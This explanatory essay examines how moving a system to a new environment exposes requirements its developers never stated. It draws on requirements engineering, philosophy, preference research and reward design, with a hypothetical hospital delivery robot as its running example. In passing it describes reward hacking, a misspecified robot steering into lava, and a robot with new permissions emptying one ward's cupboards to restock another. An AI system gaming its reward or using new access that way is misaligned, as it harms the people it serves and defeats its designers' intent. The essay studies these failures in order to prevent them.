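# How deployment in new environments reveals requirements that developers never knew they held

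## What is an unstated requirement?

An unstated requirement is something that the people responsible for a system want from it but never wrote down or programmed, and that they endorse once a case brings it to their attention. Such requirements tend to emerge when a system moves to a new environment, because the old environment satisfied them without anyone's help. The idea belongs to requirements engineering, the part of software engineering that deals with what a system is for. It applies to robots, recommender systems that choose what people see online, and language models.

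A hypothetical company builds a delivery robot for warehouses. Its managers want parcels to arrive quickly at the right workstation, and they want nobody to be injured. These are **requirements**, the conditions in the world that the people responsible for a system want it to bring about or preserve. To meet them, the developers program the robot to take the shortest open route, brake when its laser scanner detects something ahead, and announce the recipient's name and the parcel's contents on arrival, so that a busy worker need not look up. Rules like these make up the **specification**, which is whatever developers write down or encode to make a system meet its requirements. This includes the prompt for a language model and the reward function (the formula that scores behaviour) for a system that learns by trial and error.

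The scanner sweeps the aisle at knee height, which is enough in a warehouse because any gap at that height continues all the way up. The developers rely on this fact, though perhaps none of them has ever stated it. It is an **environment assumption**, a condition of the surroundings that must hold for a system that meets its specification to also meet the requirement.

Then the company sells the robot to a hospital. On the first day, it detects a patient's legs and the pole of a drip stand, steers between them, and catches the tube connecting them. On the second day, it stops at a bed in a shared room and announces a patient's name and medication to everyone present. The announcement follows the specification exactly. No developer wrote a rule about medical privacy, but they all agree with the rule when they hear what happened. The rule fits the definition of an **unstated requirement**,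 whether or not they already held it the day before.

The ward also has other kinds of problems. A confused patient starts to follow the robot down the corridor, and neither the company nor the hospital has a view on what it should do. This is an **undecided requirement**, and interviews can't uncover it because nobody has formed an answer yet. A **priority conflict** arises when the robot has to deliver blood urgently at three in the morning and its motor is loud at full speed. Everyone agrees that blood should arrive fast and that patients should sleep, but nobody has ranked the two for this case. The company judges the robot by deliveries per hour, which is a **proxy**, a measurable quantity used in place of what people actually want. Here, they want useful help for the staff.

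The company could have prepared by questioning nurses and watching them work. This is **elicitation**, which means learning requirements from people or workplaces before building or releasing a system. It could have paid people to provoke bad behaviour (**red-teaming**), or started with one corridor in daytime and expanded only if the monitoring results were good (a **staged rollout**). It could also have kept the robot within its **operating scope**, the places, conditions and tasks for which it was approved. The same terms apply to an **agent**, a language model that uses tools to take actions toward a goal the user has set. Its environment is the user's files, accounts and colleagues.

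### From the machine to the world

In the 1990s the software engineers Michael Jackson and Pamela Zave precisely defined the relation between these terms. They started by observing that a requirement concerns the world, not the computer. Zave writes that for requirements, the environment is not the most important thing, "it is the only thing". In a hospital, for example, the requirement is for medicine to reach the bedside, even if the computer does this by turning a motor. But a computer interacts with the world at only a few points, where it can read a sensor or switch a device.

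Jackson (1997), in *The meaning of requirements*, uses a lift to show how a program can control something it has no direct access to. The passenger wants the car to stop at the floor. The program cannot read the car's position, but it can switch the motor on and off and read a sensor at each floor. It therefore relies on known facts about the lift. The car rises when the motor runs upwards, and it travels another 8 inches after the motor stops. The floor sensor is on whenever the car is between 8.25 inches below the floor and 0.25 inch above it. So the program runs the motor upwards until the sensor comes on, then cuts the power. The car is then 8.25 inches below the floor, so it coasts 8 inches and stops 0.25 inch below the floor.

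The general form of the argument is

W, S ⊢ R

where R is the requirement, S the specification and W the facts about the world that hold whatever the machine does. (Jackson's own letter for these facts is E, for environment.) S has a narrower sense here than in everyday use, since it covers only what happens at the interface between machine and world. The symbol ⊢ means that one can deduce R from W and S with no further knowledge of the environment. If the deduction needs one more fact, that fact belongs in W, and somebody has to check it. Universities still teach the scheme; Godfrey, Berry and Trefler (2023), in *A reference model for requirements engineering*, call it the Zave–Jackson Validation Formula.

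R and W both describe the environment, but R states what the customer wants to be true and W states what is true. R is harder to write down than it looks. *Deriving Specifications from Requirements* (Jackson and Zave, 1995) gives the example of a coin-operated turnstile at a zoo. The customer wants nobody to enter without paying, and wants anyone who has paid to be able to enter. An engineer might turn this into strict alternation, with one entry after each coin. That turnstile would work well until the first school group arrived, but the customer doesn't want it, because alternation would inconvenience teachers who bring groups of children. Jackson and Zave therefore write only that entries must never exceed payments.

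### What a move changes

When a system moves to a new environment, the specification S usually stays the same because nobody has changed the machine. The argument can then fail because the assumptions in W don't hold in the new environment, or because the requirements in R don't capture what people need there.

A false W is the easier case to picture. If Jackson's program is used in a building where a heavier car coasts 12 inches, the car will stop 3.75 inches above the floor, even though the program still fully meets its specification. In *What are requirements?*, a draft textbook chapter, Easterbrook (2004) describes a password system that keeps strangers out of an office, where staff remember their passwords and keep them secret. The same system fails in a care home, where residents share passwords because they cannot remember them.

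A change in conditions, such as a wet runway, can also be a new environment. *Requirements and Risks*, Kang's lecture slides on machine-learning systems, describes the crash of Lufthansa flight 2904. The requirement was that reverse thrust, which slows a plane after landing, should be available if and only if the plane was on the ground. The software made it available if and only if the wheels were turning. On a wet runway the wheels failed to turn, the software overrode the pilot, and the plane ran off the end. Everyone involved had wanted a plane on the ground to be able to brake, but the software's design relied on the mistaken assumption that wheels on the ground turn.

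An incomplete R is harder to catch. When the robot announces the patient's medication, every assumption behind that rule is true, since the loudspeaker works and the recipient hears it. The deduction from W and S to R is also sound, so rechecking it will never expose the fault, which is that R leaves out a requirement. Easterbrook separates verification, which checks whether the system solves the problem as stated, from validation, which checks whether the developers found all the relevant requirements and all the relevant facts about the setting.

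Real failures can't always be clearly assigned to R or W. Kang quotes a complaint that IBM's Watson recommended treatments that were unavailable locally or conflicted with the local institution's protocols. If R was "recommend the treatment with the best evidence", then R lacked a clause. If R was "give doctors advice they can act on", then R was fine and W contained the false assumption that the same treatments are available everywhere. The more broadly R is worded, the more failures count as errors in W rather than gaps in R. A requirement as broad as "do what is good for patients" would never turn out to be incomplete, but it would be too vague for a programmer to implement.

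Whether a failure counts as a false assumption or an incomplete requirement depends partly on how people worded their aims, but the distinction affects who can fix it. Engineers can often fix a false assumption themselves with a better sensor or a narrower operating scope. If the requirement is incomplete, someone with authority has to decide what they want and what they would give up for it.

### Failures that resemble a missing requirement

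Many failures in new environments look like missing requirements and are something else. One question for each kind usually settles the matter.

| Kind of failure | In the hospital | Test question |
|---|---|---|
| Unstated requirement | The robot announces a patient's medication | Did the system meet its specification, and do the people responsible still call the result wrong once they see it? |
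| False environment assumption | It catches a drip tube | Would the same behaviour have met the stated requirement in the old surroundings? |
| Programming error | A slip in the code swaps left and right | Can a programmer point to code that departs from the specification? |
| Disobeyed rule | Its instructions exclude the isolation room, and it goes in | Had someone already given the system this rule? |
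| Changed requirement | A year later the hospital decides against robots at mealtimes | Would the same people have accepted this behaviour on the day of release? |
| Loss of accuracy | It misreads handwritten bed labels | Would the complaint vanish if the system made no more mistakes here than in testing? |

Programming errors can kill, and Jackson classifies the accidents with the Therac-25 radiotherapy machine as programming errors. But such errors may cause only a small share of software failures. Kang cites a 2007 investigation by the US National Research Council that attributed only 3 percent of fatal software accidents to bugs in code, and most failures to poorly understood requirements or usability problems. These findings are old, and they group missing requirements with false assumptions and confusing controls, so they cannot show how common unstated requirements are.

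In conventional software, a violated rule is a programming error. But a system that learned its behaviour from data or takes instructions in plain language can violate a rule without any programming error. A language model, for example, can act against a rule in its prompt even though no line of code is faulty. This is the failure people most easily mistake for a missing requirement, because in both cases the system did something that everyone agrees it should not have done. The two can be distinguished only by checking what the developers had written beforehand.

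Even the record can mislead if the rule was vague. Suppose the robot's instructions had included "respect patients' dignity". After the incident, it is easy to read medical privacy into those words. A fair test is whether a careful reader who knew nothing of the incident would have read them the same way. If not, the requirement still counts as unstated.

Strictly speaking, loss of accuracy is a special case of a false assumption, namely that new data will resemble the old. Kang lists it that way and calls it concept drift. It deserves its own row because people learn nothing new about what they want when accuracy drops; the hospital, for example, had always wanted the right bed.

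Changed requirements are the hardest to separate from unstated ones. People and their circumstances change during a project, as Easterbrook points out, and a user who tries an early prototype will usually think of new things to want. Easterbrook says most people never realised they needed a camera in their phone until they saw one. This weakens the test for an unstated requirement, which relies on people agreeing when they are shown a case, because seeing the case may have created the wish. The best available check is to ask people what they would have said on the day of release, but they may get this wrong.

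### Knowing without telling

Requirements engineers also sort information by who has it and whether it has reached the developers. *Ambiguity and Tacit Knowledge in Requirements Elicitation Interviews* (Ferrari, Spoletini and Gnesi, 2016) uses a scheme by Gervasi and colleagues that classifies information by four properties. Information is *relevant* if it matters to the system, *accessible* to someone who can use it in reasoning, acting or deciding, *expressible* if that person could put it into words, and *articulated* once they have done so. A nurse who lowers their voice at a bedside out of habit is acting on a rule about privacy, so the rule is accessible to them, though they may never have put it into words.

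Ferrari and colleagues illustrate four classes of knowledge with examples from 34 practice interviews between an analyst and customers with ideas for new software. *Known knowns* are what the customer has passed on to the analyst. A *known unknown* is a gap the analyst is aware of. For example, a public official wanted a platform to monitor EU-funded projects, and the analyst could tell that there was a current procedure to ask about. An *unknown known* is something the customer knows and the analyst does not suspect. An art historian who wanted software to help attribute paintings did not think to mention that many of the relevant photographs existed only on paper. The analyst found out by asking whether the files were .jpg or .tiff. *Unknown unknowns* are things neither the customer nor the analyst is aware of. In one interview, they discussed a smart elevator at length and neither mentioned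 safety certification.

*Unknown knowns* (2011), the abstract of a conference panel, gives several reasons why people don't share their unknown knowns: they may withhold the knowledge deliberately for personal advantage, not see that it is valuable, be unable to put it into words, or not realise they have it. In *Knowns and Unknowns*, a study of ship surveyors, Sporsem, Hatling and colleagues suggest that the failure to share is probably unintentional.

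The last of these reasons blurs the boundary between the final two classes. The panel abstract classifies knowledge that people do not realise they hold as an unknown known. Sporsem and colleagues do the same, but they also describe unknown unknowns as cases in which users are unaware of knowledge they rely on. An unstated requirement can belong to either class. The nurses could have stated the privacy rule at once if anyone had asked what happens at a bedside, but the developers did not ask because they were thinking about parcels.

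One of Ferrari and colleagues' interviews shows how hard the sorting can be. A physician wanted software to help general practitioners with skin complaints, and agreed that its purpose was to reduce needless referrals to dermatologists. But the physician's examples were about wrong diagnoses. When the analyst pointed out the mismatch, the physician hesitated for ten seconds, then said the main aim was to help general practitioners recognise whether a condition could be severe. Ferrari and colleagues class this as an unknown unknown, but the physician may have had the aim all along or may have settled on it during those ten seconds.

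### Why nobody can write the complete list

Developers cannot write down every requirement before release because, as Jackson explains, any general statement about the physical world may have an unlimited number of exceptions. Even the zoo's second requirement, that people who have paid can enter, is strictly impossible to meet. Jackson and Zave note that other visitors or a police cordon may block the way, or the visitor may decline to push the barrier. A customer would not think to mention police cordons, and no sensible engineer would consider the turnstile faulty because of one. Jackson and Zave settle for requiring that the machine itself will not prevent entry.

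The words in the list have exceptions too. Jackson tries to define "mother" and finds that the plain word leaves stepmothers and adoptive mothers in doubt, while "natural mother" leaves surrogacy in doubt. Jackson's practical standard is that a term must be clear enough for the world in which the system will operate, for as long as it operates there. "Bird" is clear enough for a children's zoo but not for the study of evolution. The same list can therefore be complete enough for a warehouse but have many gaps in a hospital.

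The people who write a list of requirements are also poorly placed to see what it lacks. Checking requirements for completeness takes a thorough understanding of the setting, according to the survey *Domain Knowledge in Requirements Engineering* (2025). A team entering a new setting has little of that understanding. In *Known and unknown requirements in healthcare*, Sutcliffe, Sawyer and colleagues (2018) set out to detect early dementia from people's computer use. At the start they knew which experts to ask and saw no obvious unknown unknowns, but they then ran into problems of terminology and found only limited consensus among the experts. Sutcliffe and Sawyer (2013) had reviewed elicitation techniques in *Requirements Elicitation* and concluded that there was no "silver bullet" for unknown unknowns.

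Longer lists of requirements create more possible conflicts. A list of 100 requirements contains 4,950 pairs, and any pair may conflict in a situation where nobody has decided which requirement takes priority. Installing the system can also change the habits of the people around it, so that facts the developers recorded are no longer true. Easterbrook weighs the cost of specification against the risk of missing a requirement. A detailed formal specification may be worth the cost for a large safety-critical system but not for many others. In both cases, developers should do enough analysis to make serious harm from a missed requirement unlikely, although some risk will always remain.

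## Did the developers hold the requirement before the failure?

Developers may not have held a requirement before the failure, although saying that deployment "revealed" it suggests that they did. When the developers of the hospital robot heard that it had announced a patient's medication in a shared room, they agreed that it should not have. They may have held that requirement all along without ever thinking about it, or they may have formed it on hearing the story. Or they may have had only a vague aim, such as treating patients considerately, and had to decide when they heard the story what that aim meant at a bedside.

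All three possibilities fit the definition of an unstated requirement, but the difference matters to anyone trying to prevent such failures, because even a good interviewer can draw out only views that people already hold.

### The game with dice

A remark in Wittgenstein's *Philosophical Investigations* (1953) is a good argument that people can hold a requirement they have never thought of. Someone asks Wittgenstein to show the children a game. He teaches them to gamble with dice, and the person objects that they didn't mean that sort of game. They surely need not have thought of excluding dice when they made the request, yet the objection seems to be a correct report of what they had asked for, not a change of mind.

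If the exclusion was not a thought, it was presumably a disposition, like the fragility a glass has before anyone drops it. The person would have objected to gambling, drinking games or knife-throwing, though none of these had occurred to them. On this account, the robot's developers held the privacy rule the day before the incident, because they would have objected to any such announcement even then.

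People can also know something without being able to put it into words. Wittgenstein compares knowing the height of Mont Blanc with knowing how a clarinet sounds. Anyone who knows the height can state it, but someone who recognises a clarinet from a single note may be unable to describe its sound. The philosopher Michael Polanyi called such knowledge tacit, and requirements engineers have adopted the term.

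*RubricCraft* (Hasanbeig, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an AI agent to add a column of totals to a sales workbook. One attempt fills the column with live formulas, and another pastes in the same numbers as fixed values. The two columns look identical until somebody corrects a sales figure, when only the formulas update. The user didn't ask for totals that update, but most people who keep a sales workbook would have wanted them even before seeing the pasted numbers.

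The example is invented, but Hasanbeig and colleagues also measured how much one can miss by reading the task alone. A language model wrote one set of grading criteria from the task description and the original workbook. A pipeline that also studied attempted solutions produced a second set. An automated judge passed 42.6 percent of 312 wrong spreadsheets using the first set and 29.5 percent using the second. The solved workbooks that defined "wrong" existed before any of the attempts, so in this case the standard came first and the later criteria matched it more closely. The attempts may not explain the whole improvement, however, because the pipeline had also seen how each solved workbook differed from the original.

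The problem with the argument from dispositions is that a person can be disposed to object to something without already holding an objection. Someone who has never tasted an olive may be disposed to dislike olives, but it would be odd to say that they had disliked them all along. Similarly, the developers may only have been disposed to form an objection once somebody told them about the ward. Wittgenstein also did not think that people have complete rules in mind. He writes that if somebody drew a sharp boundary around the word "game", he could not accept it as the one he had always wanted to draw, because he had not wanted to draw one. Someone who asks for children to be taught a game clearly does not mean gambling with dice, but they may not know whether a card game played for matchsticks is acceptable until a child asks about it.

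### Preferences that depend on the question

Psychologists have stronger grounds for thinking that people sometimes form a preference only when somebody asks for it. Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of preference between bids and choices in gambling decisions*, ran three experiments with 261 male undergraduates. The students chose between two bets, and later put a price on each bet separately. Mellers, Ordonez and Birnbaum (1992) quote one of the pairs:

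- Bet A: a 97 percent chance to win $4, otherwise lose $1.
- Bet B: a 31 percent chance to win $16, otherwise lose $1.50.

On average, A pays 0.97 × $4 − 0.03 × $1 = $3.85, and B pays 0.31 × $16 − 0.69 × $1.50, or about $3.93, so a student could reasonably prefer either. But a student with a settled preference should put the higher price on the bet they chose. Students often chose the safe bet, A, and then put a higher price on the long shot, B.

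Lichtenstein and Slovic explain the reversal by how people price bets. People start from the amount they could win and adjust it downwards, which favours the bet with the bigger prize, but they choose between bets in a different way. In *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling*, Lichtenstein and Slovic (1972) found that patrons of a Las Vegas casino, like students in a laboratory, used one strategy for choosing and another for pricing.

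The experiment gives no reason to think such a student preferred either bet before being asked. Slovic later called this the construction of preference. As Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) summarise it in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, people build a preference on the spot from whatever considerations seem relevant. For example, they choose differently when told a treatment has a 90 percent survival rate than when told it has a 10 percent mortality rate, although the two descriptions are equivalent.

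The hospital could run into the same problem. If the company asks managers how many minutes an urgent blood delivery may take, they will think about the patient who needs the blood. If it asks how loud the robot may be outside a room at night, they will think about sleep. The robot may be unable to satisfy both answers, and neither answer is more truly what the managers wanted all along.

People may not even remember what they chose. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, asked 50 people to pick the better of two AI responses and then explain their choice. On 200 occasions the explanation page secretly showed the response they had rejected. Participants noticed only 9 percent of the swaps. One participant, who had compared two answers about why Lucifer is called the morning star, praised the rejected answer as "specific and accurate", though it said Lucifer was a planet.

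Some of the 50 may have noticed and kept quiet, and 40 percent of them showed some awareness of the swaps. They also had to rely on memory because the page showed only one response. In earlier experiments that Wu cites, people noticed 13 percent of swaps between photographs of faces, but 33 to 50 percent of those in their moral and political opinions. This would be expected if people have more settled views on moral questions than on a stranger's face or an unfamiliar paragraph.

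The reversals show that people can lack a preference when considerations conflict and roughly balance. The two bets were nearly equal in value, but one offered a better chance of winning and the other a bigger prize. It is hard to imagine a wording that would make students prefer a 31 percent chance of $4 to a 97 percent chance of $4. The results therefore don't prove that all preferences are constructed, and many requirements don't involve such closely balanced considerations.

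### Vehicles in the park

The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart described a state between having a settled view and having none. In *Formalism and Rule-Scepticism*, a chapter of *The Concept of Law* (1961), he imagines a rule that no vehicle may enter the park. The rule clearly excludes cars, buses and motorcycles. In making it, the legislators decided that peace and quiet was worth excluding these. But they had not decided whether it was worth excluding a child's electric toy car.

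It is unclear whether the word "vehicle" covers the toy car, but Hart's deeper point is that the legislators have not decided what they want. They never thought of toy cars, so they never weighed quiet against the pleasure children take in them. Hart says that anyone who makes general rules works under two handicaps, "relative ignorance of fact" and "relative indeterminacy of aim". The first produces the second, because legislators who cannot foresee every case cannot have decided in advance how much they would give up in each. When the toy car turns up, they have to choose, and their choice makes the original aim more definite.

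Hart thinks that trying to solve the problem with a more detailed rule makes matters worse, because a definition fixed too early decides future cases "in the dark". Suppose the legislators define a vehicle as anything with wheels and a motor. That settles the case of the toy car, but it also bans motorised wheelchairs, which nobody wanted to ban.

The legislators' case differs from the bets because the legislators have an aim that rules out some answers. They could not admit buses and still claim to be protecting the quiet of the park. They also know they are making a decision and can give reasons for it, whereas a student who reverses a preference may not notice.

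Hart also indicates when people's aims are definite in advance. Legislators can forbid killing without waiting for cases, because very few circumstances change how anyone regards a killing, and they can list those exceptions. They can't do the same for "due care", because every precaution requires some sacrifice, and how much is acceptable varies with the situation. If that is right, people are likely to hold a requirement already when one consideration outweighs nearly everything else, and more likely to have only an aim when several considerations compete. The developers would probably have already held the requirement that the robot must not injure patients, but have had only an aim about how much noise it could make on an urgent delivery at night.

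According to *A Critical Guide to Vehicles in the Park* (Schauer, 2008), Hart held that a rule has a core of clear applications and an uncertain fringe, while Lon Fuller, another legal philosopher, insisted that the words of a rule can never settle a case by themselves. Fuller's objection has some force. An ambulance is plainly a vehicle, yet almost any legislator would say without deliberating that the rule was not meant to keep it from someone having a heart attack. Like the dice, the ambulance is an exception that people hold without having thought of it, while the toy car needs a decision. Both cases come from one short rule, so no single account explains everything a rule leaves out.

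### Changing the criteria while grading

In one study, people who judged the output of language models did some of each. Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024), in *Who Validates the Validators?*, observed nine practitioners who build products with such models. The now long-outdated GPT-3.5-Turbo had read 100 tweets and listed up to three well-known people or things mentioned in each. The participants had up to 40 minutes to develop automatic checks for these lists, and they marked individual outputs as good or bad as they worked.

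The participants needed criteria to grade, but grading also changed their criteria. Shankar and colleagues call this **criteria drift**. Sometimes participants wanted to add a criterion after seeing a new kind of bad output. One participant who had graded first reported finding rules that were not in the prompt and would have been hard to extract from it. These additions could be requirements the participants already held, like the objection to dice.

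Other changes look more like decisions. Two participants at first rejected any output that contained something other than a proper noun. After seeing how often the model broke this rule, they wanted to require only that most of the items be proper nouns. They probably hadn't meant "most" from the start, and seem to have lowered the standard to suit what the model could do.

All nine participants had accepted the instruction "Do not extract hashtags as entities", but it did not specify whether to extract the word after the hash sign. One participant took it to mean that if a tweet contained #Nike, the model should leave Nike out. Another wanted Nike in the list without the hash sign. Both received the same automatic check, which looked for the hash character and so suited only the second reading. A third participant was unsure which reading to adopt and said, "I think it's hard to know until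 you see it."

Shankar and colleagues doubt that the criteria would have settled with more time, because people were adapting them to the outputs they saw. They compare the graders to courts, which never finish refining the law. But the study cannot establish that the criteria would never settle, because most participants were grading an assigned task about tweets they had no stake in. They had little reason to arrive with firm requirements, unlike people who run a hospital ward.

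Later work has mostly confirmed the basic observation. *Who's Keeping Score?* (2026), a paper on tools for automated scoring, starts from the finding that people work out criteria by engaging with outputs, so it criticises software that makes users state all their criteria first. In *Key Considerations for Domain Expert Involvement in LLM Design and Evaluation* (2026), an ethnographic study of a chatbot project, experts made their criteria more descriptive when they first reviewed them. When they compared the chatbot's answers with an automated judge's scores, they disagreed with some of the scores. But they could not change a criterion and immediately see the new scores, and they made only small edits.

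### Signs that separate the possibilities

Three observations can help tell these possibilities apart: how quickly people object, whether they agree without consulting each other, and whether they give the same verdict when the case is reworded or presented on another day.

| Observation | They already held it | They formed it on seeing the case | They had only a vague aim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | They object at once | They may be quick or slow | They hesitate and ask what each option would cost |
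| Separate answers | People who know the setting agree | Answers scatter, or follow a shared wording | They share the aim but split on the case |
| New wording or a later day | The verdict stays the same | The verdict moves | The verdict moves until someone decides |

The speed of an answer is the weakest of these signs. A long pause suggests that someone is working something out, as with the physician who took ten seconds to say what the skin-complaint software was for. A fast answer tells us less. Wu cites Jonathan Haidt's theory that moral judgements come from rapid automatic reactions and the reasons come later. If so, people could react quickly to something they have never considered. Fluency is no better a guide, because when Wu's participants missed a swap, they justified choices they had not made at the same length, and in the same time, as choices they had made.

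Agreement is evidence of a requirement only if people answer separately, because a ward manager who speaks first can sway the others. Disagreement is hard to interpret because people may understand the same word differently. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that one person may always read "helpful" as "informative" while another always reads it as "emotionally supportive". Both are consistent, so repeating the question won't reveal the difference, and someone has to ask what they understand by the word. In a hospital, nurses and pharmacists might hold firm but conflicting requirements about bedside announcements, and the hospital would have none until somebody chose between them.

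Stability under new wording is the best-tested sign. Ghafouri and colleagues analysed ratings collected for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which developers train a language model on human judgements of its answers. In one dataset, people had rated the harmfulness of requests from 0 to 100. The researchers compared the ratings that the same person gave to two requests with equivalent meanings. The two ratings differed by no more than 15 points in 71 percent of the 281 comparisons, and by more than 30 points in 17 percent. One person gave 100 to a request for steps to override a reactor's safety controls and 0 to a reworded version.

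Most verdicts stayed the same when the wording changed, but a sizeable minority did not. Verdicts can be unstable for different reasons. One person rated the same exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions, presumably because there was nothing to have a view about. Another gave 87 and 54 to the same neutral reply about whether Kanye is a good role model, which one could call balanced or evasive. Ghafouri and colleagues treat the first case as no preference and the second as a preference constructed on the spot. They distinguish the two largely by what was being rated, because the numbers alone look similar. Some of the variation may also come from the form of the question. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) concludes that human feedback reflects both people's underlying preferences and the interface used to collect it.

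Some parts of a judgement are more stable than others. In *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation*, Zhang, Wang and Chen (2025) had 63 researchers rate the same research idea twice, typically about three weeks apart. The two ratings agreed only moderately, with a reliability of 0.59, where 1 would be perfect. A single researcher's score had to change by about 4.4 points on a ten-point scale to be confidently distinguished from noise. But the weight researchers gave to originality, feasibility and other criteria stayed much the same.

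Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) found a similar split in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*. They studied 1.26 million votes cast between May 2023 and August 2024 on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two anonymous models. For the same pair of unchanged models, the share of votes for "both are bad" rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. It rose even among votes by the same person. But the stronger model's share of the votes that picked a winner showed no trend in 2024.

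People can therefore keep their priorities while changing their minds about what is good enough. Someone investigating a failure will probably get steadier answers by asking "Which of these two announcements is worse?" than by asking "Is this announcement acceptable?" A rising standard can also make an old behaviour look like the breach of an old requirement, when people have actually come to expect more.

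The robot company could check for these signs by describing the bedside announcement to a dozen nurses separately. Half would read that the robot names the medication so that the patient can check it, and half that it tells everyone in the room what the patient is taking. A month later, each nurse would read the other version. If nearly all object both times, they almost certainly held the requirement before the robot arrived. If their answers change with the wording, they probably didn't. The company should include some new nurses in the second round, because a first answer can influence later ones. Wu cites experiments in which researchers secretly reversed people's answers to political questions, and those people then changed how they intended to vote.

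### What developers could have learned in advance

If people already hold a requirement, developers can in principle learn it before building anything by describing to them a situation close to one where it applies. Asking "What happens when the robot reaches a bed in a shared room?" would have revealed the privacy rule within a minute, though the hard part is thinking of the question.

People who have no view on a question tend to answer it anyway. Ghafouri and colleagues recall a 1964 study by Philip Converse, in which many people who answered the same political question at different times gave almost random replies. Survey researchers have also found that answers shift dramatically when "I don't know" is an option. An interviewer who asks managers to rank speed against quiet may therefore get a ranking that nobody will defend after the first night on the ward.

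Such questions need a realistic case, though not necessarily a live failure, with enough detail for people to feel the drawbacks of each option. For example, a manager can stand in the corridor at three in the morning, listen to the motor at full speed and learn how long a slower delivery would keep the surgeon waiting. One of Shankar's participants drew a similar lesson from grading, saying that the tool should make everyone look at 20 examples before choosing criteria.

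If the case exposes a vague aim, somebody must also have the authority to decide what it means. Hart describes how legislatures handle this by requiring employers to provide a "safe system" of work and leaving a specialised body to determine what that means in each industry after looking into the facts. A hospital could likewise appoint someone to decide such questions as they arise and record the reasons.

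Blame should therefore differ between the two cases. Developers who missed the privacy rule failed to ask a question that any nurse could have answered. Nobody had an answer yet about the noise at night, so at most the developers neglected to ask someone to decide.

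## How does a new environment expose a missing requirement?

A robot can work in a warehouse for months without anyone noticing that it lacks a rule, because nothing there depends on the rule. For example, a robot that announces each parcel's contents harms nobody if the parcels hold printer paper. It would behave the same way there whether its developers had given privacy great weight or none. A new environment exposes the gap when the robot faces a choice that the missing rule would have decided.

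The point can be made exact for systems that act on a reward function. Designers often write such a function as a weighted sum. They pick features of a path, such as its length or the amount of grass it crosses, and give each feature a weight. The score of a path ξ is

r(ξ) = w₁φ₁(ξ) + w₂φ₂(ξ) + … + wₙφₙ(ξ)

where each φ is a feature and each w its weight, and the system takes the path with the highest score. Suppose one feature has the same value on every path available during development. Its term then adds the same amount to every score, so it never changes which path wins. A weight of zero and a weight of minus a million fit everything the developers observed equally well.

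### The robot and the lava

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) describes a hypothetical engineer, Alice, who programs a robot to reach a target quickly and to keep off the grass where it can. Alice has only dirt and grass in mind, so she sets no penalty for lava. When the robot meets lava, it drives straight through it. A reward function with a heavy penalty for lava would have produced the same behaviour in every situation Alice had considered.

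Suppose, for example, that each step has a reward of −1. A short path to the target takes 5 steps, 3 of them over terrain that was absent from training, and a detour over familiar ground takes 9. If the new terrain has weight zero, the short path scores −5 and the detour scores −9, so the short path is better. But if Alice would want an additional penalty of c for each cell of new terrain, the short path should score −(5 + 3c), and the detour is better when c is greater than 4/3. However many maps Alice tested the robot on, the results don't depend on c, because no path on those maps crossed the new terrain.

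Hadfield-Menell and colleagues propose that a robot should treat its reward function as evidence of what the designer wants, gathered in one particular setting. They assume that designers tend to write down weights that work well, by their own true standards, on the training map:

P(w̃ | w\*, M̃) ∝ exp(β × V)

Here w̃ is the weights the designer wrote, w\* is the weights they truly hold, and M̃ is the training map. V is the average true reward that a robot following w̃ would earn on that map, and a larger β means a more careful designer. Bayes' rule turns the written weights into probabilities for the true ones. On a map without lava, a designer who dreads lava and one who doesn't mind it could have written the same reward function with equal success. The robot should therefore stay as unsure about lava as it was before it received the function.

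The robot also needs a way to act on that doubt. Suppose c is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 2. Its average is 1, so the short path has an expected score of −8 and still beats the detour. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare paths by their worst plausible score. At c = 2 the short path scores −11, so the robot takes the detour. In simple simulated maps, with lava on 5 percent of the test terrain, this method reliably kept the robot off the lava. But such a robot avoids everything unfamiliar, including, in their example, a giant pot of gold. A more recent method, in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026), trains a system against a set of plausible reward functions that correlate well enough with the true one.

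In a harder version of the experiment, the robot had no separate feature for lava. It had only 50 raw measurements of each cell, and Alice's software estimated the reward from these. The score for lava was then arbitrary, and a classifier trained only on dirt, grass and targets could mistake lava for a target. Leaving a requirement out of a learned system can therefore make the system seek what it should avoid, rather than just ignore it.

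The mathematics assumes that the true weights exist. That is plausible for lava, but when people have only a vague aim, there may be no value of c to infer.

### Five routes to exposure

Unfamiliar terrain is one of several ways in which a gap can come to light. The delivery robot could meet any of these:

- **A constant starts to vary.** The warehouse had no fire doors, but in the hospital the robot waits in a doorway and holds one open.
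- **Two accepted requirements conflict for the first time.** The robot must give way to people and arrive on time, and during visiting hours the stream of people never stops.
- **A proxy separates from its target.** A tap on "received" meant that somebody had collected the parcel, until busy nurses began tapping it to stop the beeping.
- **The system affects new people.** Warehouse staff step round a parked robot, but a patient with a walking frame cannot.
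- **The system gains reach or permissions.** The hospital lets the robot unlock supply cupboards, and it restocks one ward by emptying another's.

The missing information differs from case to case, but development never included a choice that depended on it. When two requirements conflict, the only thing the developers don't know is how much of one to give up for the other, because the warehouse always had enough quiet moments for the robot to give way and still be on time.

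A proxy rises and falls with the feature it stands in for. If the two features, φ₁ and φ₂, are always equal during development, then w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ equals (w₁ + w₂)φ₁, and the evidence constrains only the sum of the weights. It is consistent with putting all the weight on the tap or all of it on the collected parcel. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues built an example with two sensors that classified dirt, grass and targets the same way. One sensor classified lava as grass and the other classified it as a target, so a robot that relied on the wrong sensor headed for the lava.

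Harm to people who were absent from development is, strictly, another constant that starts to vary, because it was always zero during development. It deserves separate treatment because the developers may have to consult someone new to learn what the requirement is. New permissions can expose a requirement even when the building and everyone in it stay the same. They give the robot more paths to choose from, and some of those paths change things it previously could not touch. Real failures of spacecraft, recommender systems and language-model agents often combine several of these routes.

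Conflicts between accepted requirements are easy to produce on purpose. Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, had language models write over 300,000 requests that each put two reasonable values in conflict. In one, a user about to address a board asks for a paragraph promising, without caveats, that moving to the cloud will halve IT costs. Twelve models from four companies gave markedly different responses to more than 70,000 of the requests.

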